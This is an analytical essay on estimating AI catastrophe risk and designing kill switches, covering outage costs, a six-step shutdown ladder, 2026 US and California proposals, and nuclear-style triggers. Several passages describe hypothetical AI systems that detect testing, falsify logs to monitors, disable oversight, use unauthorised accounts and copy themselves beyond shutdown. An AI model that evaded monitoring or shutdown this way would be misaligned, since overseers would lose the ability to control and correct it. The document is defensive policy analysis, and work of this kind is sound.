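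AI differs from reactors on two of these points. Researchers have no counterpart to the Reactor Safety Study for loss of control, and nobody knows of a physical limit like the stock of fuel. But the alternative to advanced AI, like the alternative to reactors, isn't safe, because people would keep dying of diseases that AI might have cured. A maximin argument for permanently banning AI would repeat Elster's mistake unless its supporters could show that people would lose little from the ban. An emergency shutdown is easier to defend because the alternative is familiar. For a few weeks, people would do the work themselves or use another system, and officials can find out beforehand how well that would go.

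The lack of probability estimates is a weaker distinction than it seems, because it may be temporary. If researchers produce sound estimates of the danger and advocates of precaution still treat it as unknowable, those advocates will be in Elster's position.

### Attempts to measure AI risk

Researchers are trying to estimate the risks of AI, as the 1975 study did for reactors. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two leading methods. One starts with specific scenarios, such as a criminal group using AI to attack a company. Analysts first use past attacks to estimate how often such groups try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. Experts then judge from the AI's test scores how much it would raise each figure, and a computer combines the answers into a range of expected damage per year. The other method estimates the chance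 that a threat crosses a limit at which a company would have to pause or submit to an audit. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link.

Both work best for people misusing AI, particularly in cyberattacks, where past attacks provide a baseline. Loss of control has no such baseline. Even for cyberattacks, the baseline is disappearing because attackers use AI in ways that don't show up in incident records. Researchers will soon find it hard to say what an attack without AI looks like. Test scores don't provide a baseline either, because they measure whether a system can do something, not how likely that is to harm anyone.

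The most dangerous shortcut, which Fukushima exposed, is to assume independence. Most current models treat their parameters as independent because even ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be related. If five safeguards each fail one time in ten and the failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 times. But if one cause can defeat them all, such as an AI system that has learned to recognise when people are testing it, they could all fail together one time in ten. Two analysts with the same data could therefore produce estimates that differ 10,000-fold because they made different assumptions about independence and neither checked them.

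Analysts also have to know what might go wrong before they can estimate how likely it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that AI poses a harder problem than Knightian uncertainty, because nobody can even list the possible disasters. They propose that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and losses of each. Repeating this would gradually identify disasters that nobody had imagined. They expect the exercise to restrain overreaction as well as complacency, since some frightening stories look much less likely once somebody has to fill in every step.

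Their model is a US government programme that makes insurers prepare for terrorism. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of caesium-137 from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing from the south-west. Insurers can do this because they know what the buildings are worth and where the material would drift. They didn't have to estimate how likely the bomb was. For AI, underwriters would also have to estimate the probability, and on present evidence they would be guessing like everyone else.

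Smaller accidents may eventually give forecasters data to work with. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, so the two groups are much closer on this than they were in 2022 on the risk of extinction. A run of such accidents might help forecasters estimate the risk of larger ones, as small asteroid impacts help astronomers, but only if the largest AI failures have the same causes as the small ones.

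## What stopping an AI system would cost, and when officials may order it

Nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe, but the cost of responding to one is easier to estimate, because large computer systems fail by accident fairly often and people add up the damage afterwards. The cost depends heavily on what officials order. A kill switch is any mechanism for quickly stopping or restricting an AI system, from blocking one account to cutting power to a data centre.

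On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. It issued an export-control directive because it had concluded that the models' safeguards couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the block as temporary. In *AI already too powerful*, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, complains that officials had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, and says they had no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world".

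### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

There are in fact many options in between. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper, arrange them as a ladder:

| Step | Who acts | Why it may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the company using it | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
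| 2. Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach it in time |
| 5. Order network companies to cut the data centre off | Internet carriers and exchanges | Many companies have to act, and the legal powers are untested or unsuitable |
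| 6. Cut its electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system has moved abroad |

Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the least precise step and does the most damage. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want to do it when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify. If a system threatened civilisation, officials would probably disregard legal obstacles. In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial hacking work and loses control of it. The original developer has no access to the adapted model, which sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

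Even in that case, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. If the companies wouldn't act voluntarily, the realistic route would be a court order. Officials would also have to find the right building. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot. Data centres also have their own backup power. In July 2024, about 60 of them in northern Virginia switched to it at once after a grid fault and kept running.

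One cause could defeat several of the six steps, so having six gives less protection than it seems to. A capable system might falsify the monitoring data, mislead the managers who would otherwise shut it down, and break into the software that carries out the order. Colgan and colleagues also accept that cutting power probably won't work against a system that can move to new computers faster than officials can issue orders.

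The ladder also doesn't quite rank the steps by how much disruption they would cause. In *AI Kill Switches*, written with colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that every type of intervention can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Disconnecting one chip would disrupt far less than withdrawing a popular model from everyone who uses it, even though withdrawing the model is lower on the ladder.

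Feldgoise and colleagues say officials should look for the least disruptive intervention that will stop the incident. To do that, officials need to know where the incident started, who controls the relevant switch, how to contact them and how to check that the switch worked. People can answer most of these questions before anything goes wrong, but finding the source is harder. In July, OpenAI took 11 days to notice that its agents were misbehaving.

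Automatic shutdowns would remove some of the delay. OpenAI aims to build "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Refineries and chemical plants have used automatic shutdowns for decades. But those systems react to temperature or pressure, which engineers can measure much more reliably than an AI system's intentions. An automatic system also acts on a false alarm before anyone has checked it. Automation therefore makes most sense for the narrow steps.

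### What accidental outages have cost

The best-documented large outage began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, with health care losing the most. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined.

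CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers stayed down for days because technicians had to repair them one at a time. Officials who call a shutdown reversible usually mean that they can turn the system back on, but its users may need much longer to recover than the system takes to restart.

Failures at cloud companies, which rent computing power to others, more closely resemble a shutdown of data centres. On 20 October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia data centres disrupted thousands of websites and apps for most of a day. The estimated damage to American companies was several hundred million dollars, about a tenth of the CrowdStrike figure.

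An AI shutdown could cost less than these accidents or much more. Officials may be able to give users some warning, which CrowdStrike's customers didn't get. Users of one company's model can often switch to another's, unless officials suspect that every model has the same fault and shut them all down. But an emergency order could last for weeks while investigators look for a fault they don't understand, whereas accidental outages usually end within days because everyone wants the service back.

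Governments have shut down national internet access many times, mostly to suppress protests. The OECD estimated that Egypt's five-day shutdown in 2011 had a direct cost of at least $90 million. Deloitte estimated in 2016 that a highly connected country would lose $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people, or about $800 million a day for the United States. That figure is almost certainly too low now, since the CrowdStrike failure cost 500 companies nearly seven times as much even though most of their computers kept working.

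Electricity cuts are dangerous when they spread beyond the data centre. The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 lasted less than a day in most places, but Spain's main business federation estimated that it cost Spain €1.6 billion. Several people died, some from home generator fumes. Disconnecting a single data centre should do far less damage, provided officials know what else the data centre runs.

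### If the system has already spread worldwide

None of the six steps would be much use against an AI system running on computers all over the world. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, examined three more extreme options in November 2025. Governments could explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. They could also try to shut down the whole internet, or release a specialised AI to hunt the rogue one.

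Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Shutting down the internet might slow the system's spread and stop its copies from coordinating, but it would severely disrupt essential services. It probably wouldn't fully work either, because the internet has many alternative routes and nobody controls them all. A specialised AI would be more precise, but nobody knows whether it would work against a sophisticated opponent, and its makers could lose control of it too.

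The pulse is the clearest case of a response that could do as much harm as the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Any pulse strong enough to disable data centres across a continent would probably also disable much of the power grid and many hospitals, so the action threshold would be very high.

### Which measures the overreaction lesson counts against

The threshold formula shows how much the choice of measure matters. The figures below assume a loss of $10 trillion, as in the earlier illustrations. The costs of the middle two measures are rough estimates based on the outages. The other costs are guesses, as is the share of the loss that each measure would avert. The cost of the internet shutdown assumes that the world loses a tenth of its output for a month.

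| Measure | Cost | Share of loss averted | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block suspicious accounts | $1 million | 5% | 0.0002% |
| Stop one model for a day | $500 million | 50% | 0.01% |
| Close many data centres at once | $5 billion | 50% | 0.1% |
| Shut down the internet for a month | $1 trillion | 10% | 100% |

Someone who opposes blocking the accounts has to be almost certain that nothing is wrong. Officials would only break even on the internet shutdown even if disaster were certain. If the loss were human extinction, valued at about $14 quadrillion in one of the earlier calculations, the probability of disaster needed to justify the shutdown would fall to 0.07%, not counting the people the shutdown would kill. If one person in a thousand died because hospitals, food deliveries and water supplies failed, that threshold would rise to about 1.1%.

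Comparing each measure with doing nothing also makes the broad ones look better than they are. Officials who can take a cheaper step should ask what the broader one would add. If the cheaper step costs C₁ and averts a share e₁ of the loss, and the broader one costs C₂ and averts e₂, the broader one is better only when

$$p > \frac{C_2-C_1}{(e_2-e_1)L}$$

Suppose that stopping one model costs $500 million and averts 50% of the loss, and that closing data centres as well raises the cost to $5.5 billion and the share averted to 51%. The larger package is better than doing nothing if the probability of catastrophe is above about 0.11%, but it is better than stopping the model alone only if that probability is above 5%. At a probability of 1%, an official who considers only the larger package will approve it and waste most of the additional $5 billion.

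The Fukushima evacuation is open to the same criticism, because officials had less disruptive options, such as sheltering and iodine tablets. The lesson about overreaction is therefore a strong argument against the broadest AI measures, but a weak one against blocking accounts or pausing a single model, which do little harm and leave officials free to do more later.

Starting small is risky when a system spreads fast, because each failed step takes time and after a day or two the system may be impossible to remove. Officials may then have to take several steps at once and withdraw the unnecessary ones afterwards. If the system is confined to one company's computers, they can usually try the narrow step first.

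### The triggers that American politicians have proposed

Three proposals from 2026 would require kill switches in the United States, and they differ in what would allow someone to use one.

The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such a company to restrict or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

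- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

Examples of the last kind include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to the system's own weights. But the general definition is so broad that it might cover a customer-service agent that learned to prolong conversations to improve its ratings. That threshold would be reasonable for pausing a few accounts but far too low for a national shutdown. The bill deals with this by requiring orders to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which leaves the Secretary to decide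 what is proportionate during the emergency.

The Secretary can issue an order only after finding that an incident has occurred, which may be too late for the most dangerous failures. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in the part about the abilities companies must maintain. Under the same part, the department would consider graduated measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. Lieu wanted an option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown, and these measures are the bill's best attempt to provide one. The power to issue orders would be more useful if the Secretary could also use it when there is a credible risk, at least for the mildest measures.

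The exception for tests is another weakness. Incidents during "structured testing" don't count, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. OpenAI could have argued that the law didn't apply, although the government could have replied that the agents had left the test environment. A company would also have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is far too long if the hazard is growing.

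The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $20 million a day. For a company earning $500 million a year from the system, one day's maximum fine is more than two weeks' revenue. But a company earning $50 million a day from it would lose less by paying the fine than by obeying, at least until the government got a court order.

The Senate proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, is simpler. The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, reports that it would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The day before, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*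 (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported that senators didn't expect any of three AI bills, including Kennedy's, to move forward.

California's proposal is the most recent. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider a kill switch but did not require one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reports. The recommendations, released on 18 November, would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

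Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. This limit is sensible in most cases, because the company usually knows best how to stop its own system. But the power wouldn't have helped in July, when OpenAI hadn't refused to act but didn't know what its agents were doing. The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. That would still be too slow for a system whose copies double every few hours, though it would help a good deal with slower hazards.

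| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own judgement | Blocked from quick passage in the Senate |
| California recommendations | The state | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | Not yet law; legislators return on 7 December |

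### Objections to the proposals

Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal site Lawfare, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use is justified. The House bill at least specifies who decides, but it is much vaguer about when a full shutdown is justified. Colgan and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint, that current proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. Both complaints seem fair, since officials need to know when to order a shutdown and also need a working way to carry it out.

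Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks and possible safeguards. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay. The House bill's size limits partly address Paul's objection, because a small medical company wouldn't have to build a switch. But if its software runs on a large company's model, an order to stop that model would stop the software too.

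The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title. That claim is too strong for a switch that pauses one account, but a switch that can stop a model used in thousands of hospitals is dangerous. A hacker could use it, or an official could use it by mistake or to punish a company. Requiring two people to approve the broadest orders would reduce that risk but slow them somewhat.

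People may also be too reluctant to use an off switch. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* cites the OpenAI board's dismissal of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 as a warning. He was back within five days after staff and investors revolted. The comparison is imperfect because the dispute wasn't about a dangerous system, but an engineer who wanted to stop a company's most profitable model on a 1% suspicion could expect similar pressure.

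### How nuclear plants decide in advance

Nuclear engineers have dealt with hesitation and overreaction by agreeing beforehand which measurements will lead to which actions. Three barriers keep radioactive material inside a reactor: the metal tubes around the fuel, the sealed cooling system and the containment building. In the United States, a plant declares an "alert" if either of the first two fails or may fail. It declares a "general emergency", the most serious level, if two barriers have failed and the third has failed or may fail.

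Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once their instruments show that the plant has crossed one of these levels, and another 15 to notify state and local officials. In a general emergency, they also recommend protective actions for people living nearby. Planners worked out these actions years earlier, when they had time to weigh the radiation dose people might avoid against the harm of moving them, so nobody has to make that judgment during the emergency.

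A second set of levels applies after a release and uses radiation readings outside the plant. Under Japan's current rules, officials evacuate an area within hours if the reading reaches 500 microsieverts an hour, a level that would give someone standing outdoors 12 millisieverts in a day. At 20 microsieverts an hour, they move people out within about a week. Before 2011, Japanese officials had planned to use a computer system that predicted where the radiation would go, but it needed data about the release from the plant, which nobody had during the accident.

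Fixed levels don't guarantee a good decision. If planners set a level too low, officials will overreact every time they follow it, and faster than before. Planners also have to anticipate people for whom the standard response is dangerous. Japan's rules now allow frail patients near a nuclear plant to stay in specially protected buildings when evacuation could kill them. This exception might have saved many of the hospital patients who died in 2011.

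### What an AI version could measure

AI developers could copy the idea of barriers. The House bill already lists events that engineers could observe without judging how likely a catastrophe is. A company and its regulator might agree on responses such as these:

| Observation | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|
| An agent uses an account that nobody gave it | Stop that agent and cancel the account |
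| An agent disables its monitor or keeps working after an order to stop | Stop every copy of the model inside the company |
| Investigators find a working copy on outside computers | Tell the government and disconnect those computers |

Each response is broader than the one above it, and so is the barrier that has failed. But AI still has no unit like the millisievert to relate these observations to harm, so the first levels would be a matter of judgement.

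Companies can, however, measure how often each event happens when nothing serious is wrong. Suppose a company runs a million agents a day and one in 100,000 uses an unauthorised account, which sets off ten alarms a day. If stopping one agent wastes $1,000 of work, responding to every alarm costs $10,000 a day, which is trivial. If every alarm led to a $500 million shutdown, the company would have to close. A company can use these counts to work out which responses it can afford to make automatic, but not to estimate the probability of disaster.

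Someone outside the company has to check the measurements, because the company loses money when a level is crossed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every nuclear power plant. California's panel wants the state to license independent AI auditors and consider assigning them to companies, instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR, which does such audits, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues.

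Unlike fallout, which can't tamper with a dose meter, a capable AI system might alter the logs that auditors read. Some measurements should therefore come from equipment the system can't reach, such as separate devices that record network traffic. These devices would show much less about what the system is doing than its logs would, but auditors could trust them more.

### Planning around the response

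Officials can find out how well they would respond to a disaster even if they can't say how likely it is. American defence planners took a similar approach around 2001, when they moved from designing forces for wars against particular enemies to asking what the forces needed to be able to do against many possible enemies. This method is known as capability-based planning.

For AI, a drill can show, for example, how many hours a company needs to stop every copy of a model, whether anyone at the data centre answers the phone at night, and how long a hospital can manage without the system. California's panel would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.

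Suppose a drill shows that a full shutdown takes 36 hours, and better preparation would cut this to 12. In the earlier example of copies that double every four hours, the chance of removing them all would rise from 0.6% to 92%. This improvement is large whether the probability of an escape is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand, though that probability affects how much money is worth spending on the preparation.

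Drills also reduce C, the cost of the response. For more than a decade, Netflix has deliberately switched off some of its own servers so that its engineers can find and fix the parts of the service that fail without them. A hospital that practises working without its AI scheduling system for an hour each month will suffer less disruption if the government stops that system for a week. Drills are worthwhile even if no AI system ever escapes, because they also prepare organisations for ordinary outages.

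A well-known drawback of the method is that planners who don't consider how likely each threat is can always think of another ability they want. This can lead to overspending, as it has in defence budgets. Hourly drills and a list of telephone numbers are cheap enough that the drawback hardly matters, but a proposal to build a second internet for emergencies would need some estimate of the risk.

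### Ending an order

The House bill has detailed rules for issuing an order but almost none for ending one. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the Secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the Secretary to reconsider doesn't suspend the order, which is reasonable in an emergency. But if a company repairs the fault in the third week, the bill provides no set procedure for getting the order lifted and doesn't specify what the company would have to prove.

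This omission matters because much of the harm at Fukushima came from how long people stayed away. Japan did eventually set publicly known conditions for lifting its evacuation orders. Basic services had to be largely restored, officials had to consult the local authorities and residents, and the yearly dose had to be reliably below 20 mSv, a limit that critics can dispute.

An order to stop an AI system could expire after a week unless officials renewed it. They would need only a credible warning to issue it, because they wouldn't have had time to learn much more. To renew it, they would have to present evidence from their investigation, with stronger evidence each time. The House bill already requires companies to preserve the model's weights and activity records after an order, so investigators could examine them.

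Officials could also decide in advance how low the risk must fall before they restart the system. Suppose they initially put the chance that it is dangerous at 1% and agree to restart it once that chance falls below 0.02%. They test a saved copy in isolation, using tests that detect a dangerous system nine times in ten and never flag a safe one. If the copy passes one test, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If it passes a second, independent test, the chance falls to about 0.01%, which is low enough to restart. If the system can recognise that it is being tested, the second result may add nothing, and investigators would need a different kind of evidence, such as finding and removing the fault that caused the alarm.

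The restart can be gradual too. A company could first restore the system for a few users, without letting it connect to outside networks, and then lift these limits as it passes further checks. Hospitals and other users who suffer most from the shutdown could get access first if they can use the system safely under the initial limits. A complete shutdown might then last only a few days, even if investigators needed months to find out what went wrong.
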